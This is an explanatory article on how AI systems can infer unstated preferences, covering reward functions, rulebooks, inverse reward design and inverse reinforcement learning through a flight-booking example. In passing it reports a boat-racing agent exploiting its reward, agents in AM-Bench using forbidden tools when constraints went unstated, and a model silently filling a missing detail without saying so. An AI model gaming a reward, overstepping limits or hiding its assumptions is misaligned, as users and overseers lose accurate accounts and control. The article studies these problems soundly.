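# Inferring human preferences from past choices when an explicit specification is silent

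## What it means for a specification to be silent

An AI system that acts for someone usually works from an explicit statement of what that person wants, such as a traveller's typed request, a carmaker's list of driving rules, or an engineer's formula for scoring outcomes. Such statements rarely cover every choice the system will face. When a statement doesn't cover a choice, the person's earlier choices are an obvious source of guidance. Researchers study how far those choices can stand in for the missing instruction, and when the system should ask the person instead. The problem is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people actually want, though economists, lawyers and philosophers have long worked on versions of it.

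Suppose an assistant must book a flight that arrives by 09:00 and costs at most $400. Two flights qualify, one direct and one with a single stop, and the assistant must decide which to book. The traveller's rule doesn't mention stops, but the assistant has a record of the traveller's earlier bookings.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-player game based on a similar case. The user knows which kinds of flight are good, but the assistant does not. In the first round, the user describes the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant sees three new flights and either guesses the best one or asks for another description. Both players lose points for a wrong guess, and they earn more for a right guess if the assistant did not need help.

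The field describes such situations using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to increase the reward it receives. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as which flights still have seats and what the traveller has already booked. An action is something the system can do, such as booking a flight, and it leads to a new state. A feature is a measurable property of an outcome, such as price, arrival time or number of stops. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, stated or not. A demonstration is an observed choice or course of action used as evidence of a preference. Each of the traveller's earlier bookings can serve as one.

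### Three forms of specification

A specification explicitly states which options are allowed and how they rank, in a form the system acts on. It is commonly one of three types.

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible. Often the number is a weighted sum of features:

r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, each f measures one feature of it, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts for or against the outcome. Lin and colleagues used eight features and drew each weight from five values between −1 and 1. A traveller who dislikes stops has a negative weight on them, and one who does not care has a weight of zero.

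Written rules are the second form. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for instance, can count the time a car spends above 45 km/h. A "rulebook" puts the rules in order of priority, though it need not rank every pair. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) still uses this definition and notes that a rule can encode comfort or a user's preference as well as law.

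The third form is an instruction in plain language, such as the traveller's request. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, sorted the information an instruction can lack into four kinds: goal, constraints, inputs and context. Lin and colleagues found that even the users in the flight game who tried to describe everything they cared about left the trade-offs between features unclear.

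### What counts as a gap

A gap is a choice between available options that the specification does not settle. The logic of preference makes this exact. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a relation a preorder if every option is at least as good as itself and the relation carries over from one pair to the next (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). The relation is complete if, for every pair, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. Nothing in the definition of a preorder demands completeness, and a specification may well lack it. (So may a person's own preferences.)

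Many unranked pairs do no harm. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. A specification therefore has a gap exactly when there are two permitted options, x and y, that no other permitted option strictly beats, and neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds. In a tie, both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, so the specification ranks the two as equally good.

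In a driving example from Censi and colleagues, a car comes upon an obstacle and can take four paths, each longer than the one before. A 1 in the table marks a violation.

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rulebook gives avoiding a blocked path the highest priority and keeping the path short the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Path a ranks below all the others because the obstacle blocks it, and d ranks below c because it is longer. The rulebook does not rank the remaining two paths, b, which passes close to the obstacle but stays in the lane, and c, which leaves more room but crosses the line. Putting lane keeping above clearance would select b, and the reverse would select c.

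The gap is even clearer in the flight case. The traveller's rule separates acceptable flights from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones. Both flights are acceptable, so the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

### How a reward function hides its gaps

Suppose an engineer turns the traveller's rule into a reward function that gives 1 to any flight arriving by 09:00 for at most $400, and 0 to any other. Both flights score 1. Any two numbers can be compared, so the order is now complete and the specification no longer appears to have a gap. But the traveller gave no information about stops, and the equal scores imply indifference to them. Rulebooks can lose the same information. Censi and colleagues prove that two outcomes count as equivalent exactly when they violate every rule to the same degree, and our two flights violate neither rule. A tie in a formal specification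 may therefore reflect a considered judgement that either option will do, or only the absence of a stated preference, and the score is the same in both cases.

The problem gets worse when the formula contains other features, because they break the tie. If it also gives a small reward for lower prices and the one-stop flight costs $5 less, the system books that flight. The number of stops has a weight of zero because nobody thought to include it, so any saving decides the choice.

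In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else, and a tiny advantage on the task can then justify serious damage elsewhere. Penalising broken vases would protect the vase, but a designer can hardly list every such object in advance. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) simulates a similar case in which Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot that followed her stated reward broke the vase. One response is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant rather than as a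 complete statement of it, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does.

The difficulty resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to state the effects of actions in logic and found that they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that someone paints and then moves. Without a separate formula stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour, one can't conclude that it keeps its new colour. With M actions and N properties, a designer would need almost M × N such formulas. Logicians have largely solved this technical problem by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Shah and colleagues draw a parallel between the frame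 problem and rewards, which tend to specify the task and omit what should stay as it is. But the logicians' default works because most things stay the same when someone acts, and no comparable regularity shows whether a traveller minds changing planes.

### Silence, ambiguity and conflict

In the strict sense, an instruction is ambiguous when its words have more than one meaning, though people often use the term for any unclear instruction. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should hold back from acting, includes instructions with the verb "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. A specification can be silent even when its words have only one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit one of them. Every word is clear, but the listener still does not know which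 one he will visit. Likewise, "a flight that arrives by 09:00" has one meaning, and both flights fit it.

AI agents behave differently when instructions are ambiguous than when they are missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five language models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7%. When the constraints were ambiguous, compliance fell to 46.6%. When the constraints were missing, agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs but complied with the omitted constraints in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

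That zero describes what agents do when nobody mentions a limit. The evaluators graded agents against restrictions the agents had never seen, in environments the researchers had stocked with forbidden tools. The result leaves open whether a careful person could have guessed the limit. Given the completion rate, a user who checked only whether the work was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

A specification conflicts with itself when it contains more rules than can be obeyed at once. A driver who can avoid a collision only by crossing a double line, for example, must break one of two rules. A priority between the rules resolves the conflict, and Censi and colleagues put avoiding the collision first. Without a priority, the conflict leaves two options unranked, as with paths b and c, and so creates a gap of its own. In that kind of gap, the specification names both considerations but does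 not rank them, whereas in the flight case it does not mention the relevant consideration, stops.

### Why specifications fall silent

Contracts, like specifications, leave some cases unaddressed. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. They conclude that gaps in reward functions, like gaps in contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right behaviour for every possible input and output.

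Writers sometimes leave choices open on purpose. Censi and colleagues follow the maxim that "good specifications specify little" and leave details that nobody cares about to the implementation. Parties to a contract may also postpone a term until they know more, or expect a court to supply it. But deliberate silence does not prove indifference, because people also skip details they care about when spelling them out would take more effort than it seems worth.

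A specification can also be silent because its writer forgot to mention something. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens easily because people overlook preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. The vases around Alice have always been intact, so she has had no reason to think about broken ones.

A specification can also be silent because its writer never imagined the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling among the targets without finishing the race, a strategy the designers had not foreseen.

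Any of the three causes could explain why the traveller's rule does not mention stops. The traveller may not mind them, or may have flown direct for years and forgotten that there was anything to mention. Or the airline may have added the one-stop connection last week, and the traveller does not know that such a flight could land before nine. The rule is worded the same way in each case, so the assistant cannot learn the cause from the rule alone.

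### What a system can do about a gap

Four responses are open to the assistant:

- It can infer. It studies the earlier bookings, estimates which flight the traveller would choose, and books that one.
- It can ask the traveller whether a stop is acceptable, and wait for the answer.
- It can use a default, an option fixed in advance for cases that neither the specification nor the evidence settles. "Take the cheaper flight" is one possible default.
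- It can leave the choice open, for example by sending the traveller both flights and booking neither.

All of these depend on the assistant noticing the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents that receive vague queries, sorts their behaviour into three groups: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. In one case from *AgentAbstain*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash model received an instruction that lacked a critical detail, picked 2020, and did not mention having made a choice. A booking assistant that behaved this way would book a flight, perhaps the first in the search results, and the traveller might never learn that there were other options.

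## Reading the specification itself as evidence

The assistant can learn more about why the traveller's rule leaves out stops if it knows which flights the traveller was looking at while writing it, since the wording alone doesn't explain the omission. If all of those flights were direct, the traveller didn't need to mention stops to get a good flight, so the omission doesn't indicate whether they care about stops.

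Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a method on this observation in 2017 and called it inverse reward design (IRD). In reward design, an engineer writes a formula to make a system behave well. IRD works backwards from the formula the engineer wrote, called the proxy reward, to estimate the one the engineer meant, called the true reward.

### From the proxy back to the true reward

The method has four steps:

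1. The designer has certain situations in mind (the training situations) and writes a proxy that produces good behaviour in them.
2. The system takes a large set of candidate true rewards. For each one, it works out how good the proxy's behaviour in the training situations would be by that standard.
3. It raises the probability of candidates that make the proxy a sensible choice and lowers the rest. Two candidates that agree about everything in the training situations keep the odds they had before, however much they differ elsewhere.
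4. In a new situation, it checks whether the surviving candidates still agree. They tend to come apart where the designer did not look.

The second step rests on an assumption about how designers choose:

P(proxy | true reward, training situation) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward)

The left side is the probability that a designer who wants the true reward, and is thinking of the training situation, writes this proxy. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The training situation is a model of states, actions and their consequences, without a reward. The expected true reward is the average score, by the designer's real standard, of what the system does in training when it follows the proxy. The number β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and as β grows the best proxies take nearly all the probability. This is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice, in which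 people make serious errors less often than minor ones. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the proxy. It multiplies the probability of the proxy under each possible true reward by that reward's prior probability, and the product is proportional to the reward's probability given the proxy.

Suppose the assistant thinks a traveller is equally likely to be indifferent to stops or to lose one unit of value per stop. Either kind of traveller could write a rule that penalises stops or one that omits them. If every flight the traveller considered when writing the rule was direct, both rules lead to the same bookings, which are worth the same to both kinds of traveller. Both kinds are then equally likely to write the rule that omits stops, so the odds remain even after the assistant reads it, whereas a literal reader would set the weight on stops to zero.

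The formula is hard to turn into a probability. The system must divide the exponential for the actual proxy by the sum of the exponentials for every proxy the designer might have written, and each term in that sum requires working out how a system would behave in training under that proxy. The sum also differs from one candidate true reward to the next, so it doesn't cancel. The system can't leave the sum out either, because a candidate that scores every possible behaviour highly would then seem to explain any proxy.

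Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. The other uses the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and adds up possible courses of action instead of possible proxies. In this second approximation, β is the number of demonstrations the proxy counts for. The system works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times (ten times if β = 10).

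### Lavaland

The first tests took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves towards a target. The true reward favours short routes and penalises grass and lava. The designer, Alice, expects only dirt, grass and targets. Her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared how often a robot using IRD and a robot that took the proxy literally entered lava squares.

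In the simpler experiments, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, so the proxy, which the researchers drew at random, included a weight for lava. No training map contained lava, so any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour there, and the IRD robot did not rely on the one it was given. In a variant, the robot had two sensors that indicated the same terrain in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally might head for the lava, whereas the IRD robot went to the target that both sensors identified. IRD reduced the number of runs that hit lava in both cases.

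A real designer who forgets about lava will not have built a lava detector. In the harder experiments, the robot therefore couldn't observe terrain type directly and instead received 50 raw measurements for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give +1 to targets, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, she fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of those terrains, and IRD avoided lava about as well as it had with the ready-made feature. Formulas that happened to penalise lava fitted the training maps just as well as hers, so IRD still treated them as possible.

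In the other version, Alice first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, then wrote her proxy in terms of those labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so it must give each lava square one of the other three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square as a target. IRD has difficulty recovering a distinction that an earlier stage of the system has discarded. A booking system that stored one-stop and direct flights under the same code would have the same problem.

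No human designers took part in these experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modeled designers' errors as unsystematic and left systematic errors to later work.

### Acting on the remaining candidates

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still drive into it, because a robot that maximises average reward over the remaining candidates behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used risk-averse planning, in which the robot draws a sample of candidates and takes the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Picking the worst candidate afresh at each step worked better than picking one for the whole route. A single pick requires the sample to contain one candidate that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

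A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all the feature values doesn't affect a planner that maximises the average, but it can change what a worst-case planner chooses. If the one-stop flight happens to be the zero point on every feature, the assistant will book it unless the direct flight is better under every remaining candidate. In Lavaland, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference, so a robot in doubt fell back on routes like the ones Alice had seen. When the starting position is the reference, a robot in doubt tries to stay where it is. For the booking assistant, the first fallback roughly corresponds to booking the kind of flight the traveller had in mind, and the second to booking nothing.

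The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids new things whether or not they are harmful. It would steer round a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If the direct flight costs $390, the one-stop flight costs $240 and the traveller doesn't mind stops, a cautious assistant that books the direct flight wastes $150.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) made this caution a fixed rule for a simulated ground robot. The robot had no proxy and learned from a small set of human demonstrations. When its uncertainty about a terrain's weight passed a threshold, it gave that terrain the lowest weight available. It avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios. The rule would also give the lowest weight to unfamiliar but harmless gravel. Detours take time and energy, so the researchers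 judged the robot on path length as well as risk.

### Asking the designer

A system that knows where it is uncertain can ask the designer a question. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She first penalises only price, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise red-eyes, so the agent buys one on its next task.

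Plain IRD would learn from Alice's final formula only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, not how she ranks the flights she rejected. The active version therefore asks her to choose between two formulas that both ignore stops. One would book an overnight flight for $6, and the other a daytime flight for $8. Alice wants neither flight, but when she picks the second formula, the system learns that she dislikes red-eyes enough to pay $2 more to avoid one. The system chooses the question whose answer should reveal the most about the true reward, after discounting the part of her answer that is likely to be noise. Another kind of question fixes most of the weights and lets her adjust one or a few.

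In tests with 100 flights and 20 features, the system chose better among unseen flights after as few as five small questions than it did with full IRD. It learned more from the first question when the set of formulas was large, but more from small sets once the best training behaviour was clear. The researchers simulated Alice's answers and assumed that large sets were no harder for her than small ones.

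Every answer concerns behaviour in the training situation, so the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that was absent there. It could reveal that a user dislikes red-eye flights that were in the original search results, but not what the user thinks of a connection the airline added last week. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the questioning to situations the system meets in use. The system collects new environments into a batch, picks the question with the highest expected gain across the batch, and updates its beliefs before starting the next. Meanwhile it plans cautiously, either by planning for the worst case or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward.

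In grid-world tests, this method adapted quickly to features that earlier batches had lacked. But the person has to answer each question once for each environment, because the formula that does best in one may do badly in another. Liampas also observed "blindness to success", a reluctance to pursue good outcomes that comes with simple forms of cautious planning.

### What an omission conveys

The result changes if the traveller had a one-stop flight in view. Suppose the search results contained one direct and one one-stop flight, both early and cheap enough. The silent rule picks either with equal chance, while a rule that penalises stops picks the direct one. A traveller who is indifferent to stops is equally likely to write either rule. A traveller who dislikes them would lose half a unit on average by writing the silent rule, and with β = 4 would write it only about 12% of the time. Starting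 from even odds, the assistant should put the chance that the traveller is indifferent at about 81%. With β = 1, which assumes a more careless traveller, the chance is only 57%.

The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning in conversation. His theory assumes that speakers cooperate and follow certain maxims. One is the maxim of Quantity, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises as being as informative as required but not overly so. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this parallel, with the reward designer as the speaker.

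On this reading, the omission is a reason not to fill the gap, because a traveller who cared about stops might have said so. If the assistant infers a preference about stops from old bookings and acts on it, it may override an indifference that the traveller has more or less expressed. The traveller may have repeatedly booked direct flights only because they were the cheapest on those days.

The inference is reasonable when the speaker knew the option was there, could have mentioned it with little effort and had reason to think the listener would notice the omission. It fails most clearly when the speaker never considered the option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot that watches someone buy peanuts but is wrong about which packs were available. The robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's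 most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one possible and updates towards the opposite of the true reward. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake when it reads indifference into a rule whose author had never seen an early one-stop flight.

People also differ in how much they mean to convey. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare robots that assume a person is choosing actions to teach them with robots that assume the person is just pursuing the goal. They prove that in any game where the person and robot share a payoff, wrongly assuming the person is just pursuing the goal is safer than wrongly assuming the person is teaching. Experiments with human data supported the result.

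When Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) applied IRD to language in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, they found a similar risk. In their simulation, a speaker helps a listener choose mushrooms by naming one to pick or describing the value of one feature, such as "blue is bad". A listener who reasons about why the speaker chose those words can also learn about the features the speaker left out.

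How much the listener can learn depends on how far ahead the speaker was looking. A speaker who cares only about the current patch will mention whatever separates the mushrooms in it, while one who is thinking of future patches will describe what matters in general. When the speaker was thinking only of the current patch and the listener assumed a longer view, the listener overgeneralised and did worse than one who took the words literally. A listener that treated the speaker's horizon as unknown, and inferred it together with the rewards, drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that loss. The traveller's rule could likewise be a standing policy or a note about Tuesday's search results.

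Asking people to state everything doesn't fully solve the problem. In a building game in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), one language model described a structure for another to build, and longer messages made the intended structure harder to recover. Efficient speakers normally leave some things out, so listeners have to learn whose omissions they can rely on.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn this. A model built block structures from the instructions of two speakers, each of whom gave 20 instructions and left out the colour or the number of blocks in 12 of them. The natural guess was that the missing detail matched the structure just built. That guess was always right for one speaker, Pia, but was right in only four of the 12 cases for the other, Lisa. The model saw the intended structure after each turn, so it could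 learn the difference.

The three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025) made the natural guess for Pia in 89% to 98% of cases. All three reported lower confidence when Lisa left something out, though Claude's ratings fell by only 0.1 on a four-point scale. In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A model that had worked out how the two speakers differ would ask Lisa about every omission and never ask Pia.

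| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models adjusted much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 guessed for both speakers, and the other two models asked questions at nearly the same rate for both. In a version of the task where questions went unanswered, people who asked at least one question did so in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. The models correctly identified Pia as easier to follow, but they attributed this to Lisa omitting more, when both omitted equally often.

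### Gaps in the specifications of language models

The 2017 method, IRD, needs a list of features and a planner that it can run for every candidate reward, and a written policy for a language model provides neither. But IRD's last step, checking where candidates that fit the same specification disagree, has a close counterpart that compares trained models instead of candidate rewards.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from twelve models, scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains them to follow a published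 document called the Model Spec. If models trained on the same document answer very differently, the document may not have settled the question.

The researchers had three of the twelve models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, judge the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. This meant o3 also judged its own answers. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. When five quite different answers all fail, the specification itself is a likely cause, and a closer reading revealed principles that contradicted each other or had more than one interpretation. On other requests, the models gave very different answers that all passed. Those requests come closest to a gap in the sense used here, because the specification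 permits several options without ranking them.

The judges' verdicts are open to doubt, since any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they read the same principle differently. The requests were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into such problems.

Engineers can use the same comparison on specifications that have nothing to do with values. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), language models proposed places where mobile network standards were underspecified, and the researchers tested the proposals on two independently built programs. They found 60 groups of cases in which the programs behaved differently. In 32, the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16, the programs' internal states differed, which became visible only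 after a later operation. For example, one standard has no rule for a message that names an inactive data session. One program frees a session in response and the other disconnects the device, so an attacker who can inject such a message could cut someone off.

Disagreement is much better evidence than agreement in these tests. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which a second model disagreed with the first on one unit, which exposed a faulty translation that had already passed. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right because models share training data and defaults. If five booking assistants all default to the cheapest flight, they will all choose the one-stop flight, and the comparison will not reveal the gap.

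## Inferring a preference from observed choices

The traveller's earlier bookings can supply what the rule leaves out. Each time the traveller booked a direct flight while a cheaper one-stop flight was on sale, they paid more to avoid the stop, and the price difference is a clue to how much they dislike stops. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

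### From bookings to a belief

The Bayesian version resembles inverse reward design, but it starts from a person's choices instead of a written formula. The system lists the preferences the person might have and gives each a prior probability. A behavioural model, which describes how people are assumed to act on what they want, gives the probability of the observed choices under each preference. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to update the priors, and the system takes the action with the highest expected value under the updated probabilities.

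Suppose avoiding a stop is worth either $100 or $20 to the traveller, and the assistant assigns equal probability to each value. In each earlier booking, the direct flight cost $60 more than the one-stop flight. Booking direct would leave the traveller $40 better off if avoiding a stop is worth $100, and $40 worse off if it is worth $20.

People misread timetables and click the wrong button, so one booking doesn't prove anything. The assistant allows for this by using the Boltzmann-rational model. If the one-stop flight counts as zero and v is what avoiding a stop is worth, then

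P(direct | v) = exp(β(v − 60)) / (exp(β(v − 60)) + 1)

With β at 0.05 per dollar, the traveller who would pay $100 books direct with probability 0.88, and the traveller who would pay $20 does so with probability 0.12. After one direct booking, Bayes' rule gives

P(v = 100 | direct) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Each additional direct booking multiplies the odds by about 7.4, the ratio of 0.88 to 0.12. A one-stop booking divides them by the same factor, so it cancels one direct booking, and the order of the bookings doesn't matter.

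| Earlier bookings | Belief that avoiding a stop is worth $100 | Average value of avoiding a stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | $60 |
| One direct | 0.88 | $90 |
| Two direct | 0.98 | $99 |
| Three direct | 0.998 | $100 |
| Two direct, one one-stop | 0.88 | $90 |

To maximise expected value, the assistant should book the direct flight whenever the extra cost is below the average in the last column. If the direct flight costs $75 more today, an assistant with no history books the one-stop flight, but one that has seen a single direct booking books the direct flight.

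The assistant needs the traveller's history only when the direct flight costs between $20 and $100 more, because the two kinds of traveller want different flights only in that range. Both want the direct flight if it costs $5 more, and neither wants it if it costs $150 more.

How strongly a booking counts as evidence also depends on the prices at the time. If the direct flight had cost only $10 more in an earlier booking, either kind of traveller would probably have taken it, so that choice would raise the belief in $100 only from 0.50 to 0.61. Choosing the one-stop flight to save $10 would have been much stronger evidence, cutting the belief to about 0.03.

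The results in the table depend heavily on two assumptions. One is the value of β, which the assistant did not observe. With β at 0.01, three direct bookings raise the belief only to 0.77. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers one interpretation of β. It derives the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

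The other assumption is that each booking is a separate decision. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) explicitly makes this assumption for robots, that a person giving a new demonstration does not take the earlier ones into account. But a traveller who chose a flight once and then pressed "book again" twice has made roughly one decision, so the belief should stay near 0.88 even though the record shows three direct bookings.

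### Language models on the flight task

The exact calculation is still feasible with several hundred candidates, so it is a useful standard for judging other systems. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the flight game from Lin and colleagues so that the assistant sees only the user's choices, without any descriptions. Each of 624 simulated users had strong, weak or no preferences about departure time, duration, stops and cost. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had picked. After each round, the researchers tested its recommendations on 100 new sets of flights.

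An assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had hardly improved since the first. Human volunteers who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%. Extending the game to 30 rounds or asking the models to reason step by step did not help much.

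Training improved the models' performance. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on records of the exact Bayesian assistant's guesses, including its early mistakes, and their scores after five rounds rose to between 68% and 76%. Training them on the correct answers instead raised the scores only to between 53% and 62%. The researchers had expected this, because a model trained on correct answers from the first round learns to answer with certainty before it has enough evidence, whereas one trained on the assistant's guesses can learn how much to adjust to the evidence so far. The skill carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products.

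Good recommendations don't show that a model holds anything like the belief in the table. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of one of these models, a version of Google's Gemma 2. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers, more accurately in the Bayes-trained version than in the version trained on correct answers. When they inserted a different belief there, the recommendations shifted, but only partly. The Bayes-trained version also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the exact assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. So a trained model can carry out something close to the calculation, but it doesn't reproduce it reliably.

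### From single choices to sequences of actions

Demonstrations are often whole courses of action. A traveller may accept a long layover on Monday because it makes a Tuesday meeting easier to reach, and an assistant that looked only at the layover would conclude that the traveller likes long layovers. The assistant could in principle treat each complete course of action as one option and apply the same formula, but the number of options grows exponentially with the number of steps.

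Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, avoids the long list by working backwards one step at a time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it in full. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, three equations describe how the person acts:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V over the states that may follow

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

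P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s is a state, a is an action and r is the reward. Q is the value of taking an action now and then continuing in the same slightly error-prone way, and V is the value of being in a state. The last equation is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to long-run value instead of immediate reward. (There is no β because the scale of the reward does its job.)

To find the reward, the system repeats a cycle:

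1. It starts with a guess at the weight of each feature.
2. It computes Q and V from the last step back to the first.
3. It uses the resulting probabilities to predict how much of each feature the person would accumulate, such as the number of stops in a year.
4. It compares the prediction with the demonstrations and adjusts the weights. If the traveller made two stops in the year and the current weights predict seven, the weight on stops goes down.
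5. It returns to the second step and continues until the predictions match.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, these adjustments also lead to the weights that make the observed actions most probable.

If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the features the system uses, a system that matches the person's average total for each feature earns the same true reward on average, even if it has the weights wrong. This guarantee covers only the situation in which the person gave the demonstrations, because weights that fit the demonstrations may still lead to the wrong behavior elsewhere.

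Many policies may match the features, and the method picks the least predictable one (the one with the highest entropy) because any more regular pattern would build in assumptions the data do not support. "Causal" means that the method measures the unpredictability of each action given only what the person knew at that moment. An older version, maximum entropy IRL, measures it over complete histories, including events the person could not foresee. The two agree when each action's outcome is certain, but can differ badly when outcomes depend on chance.

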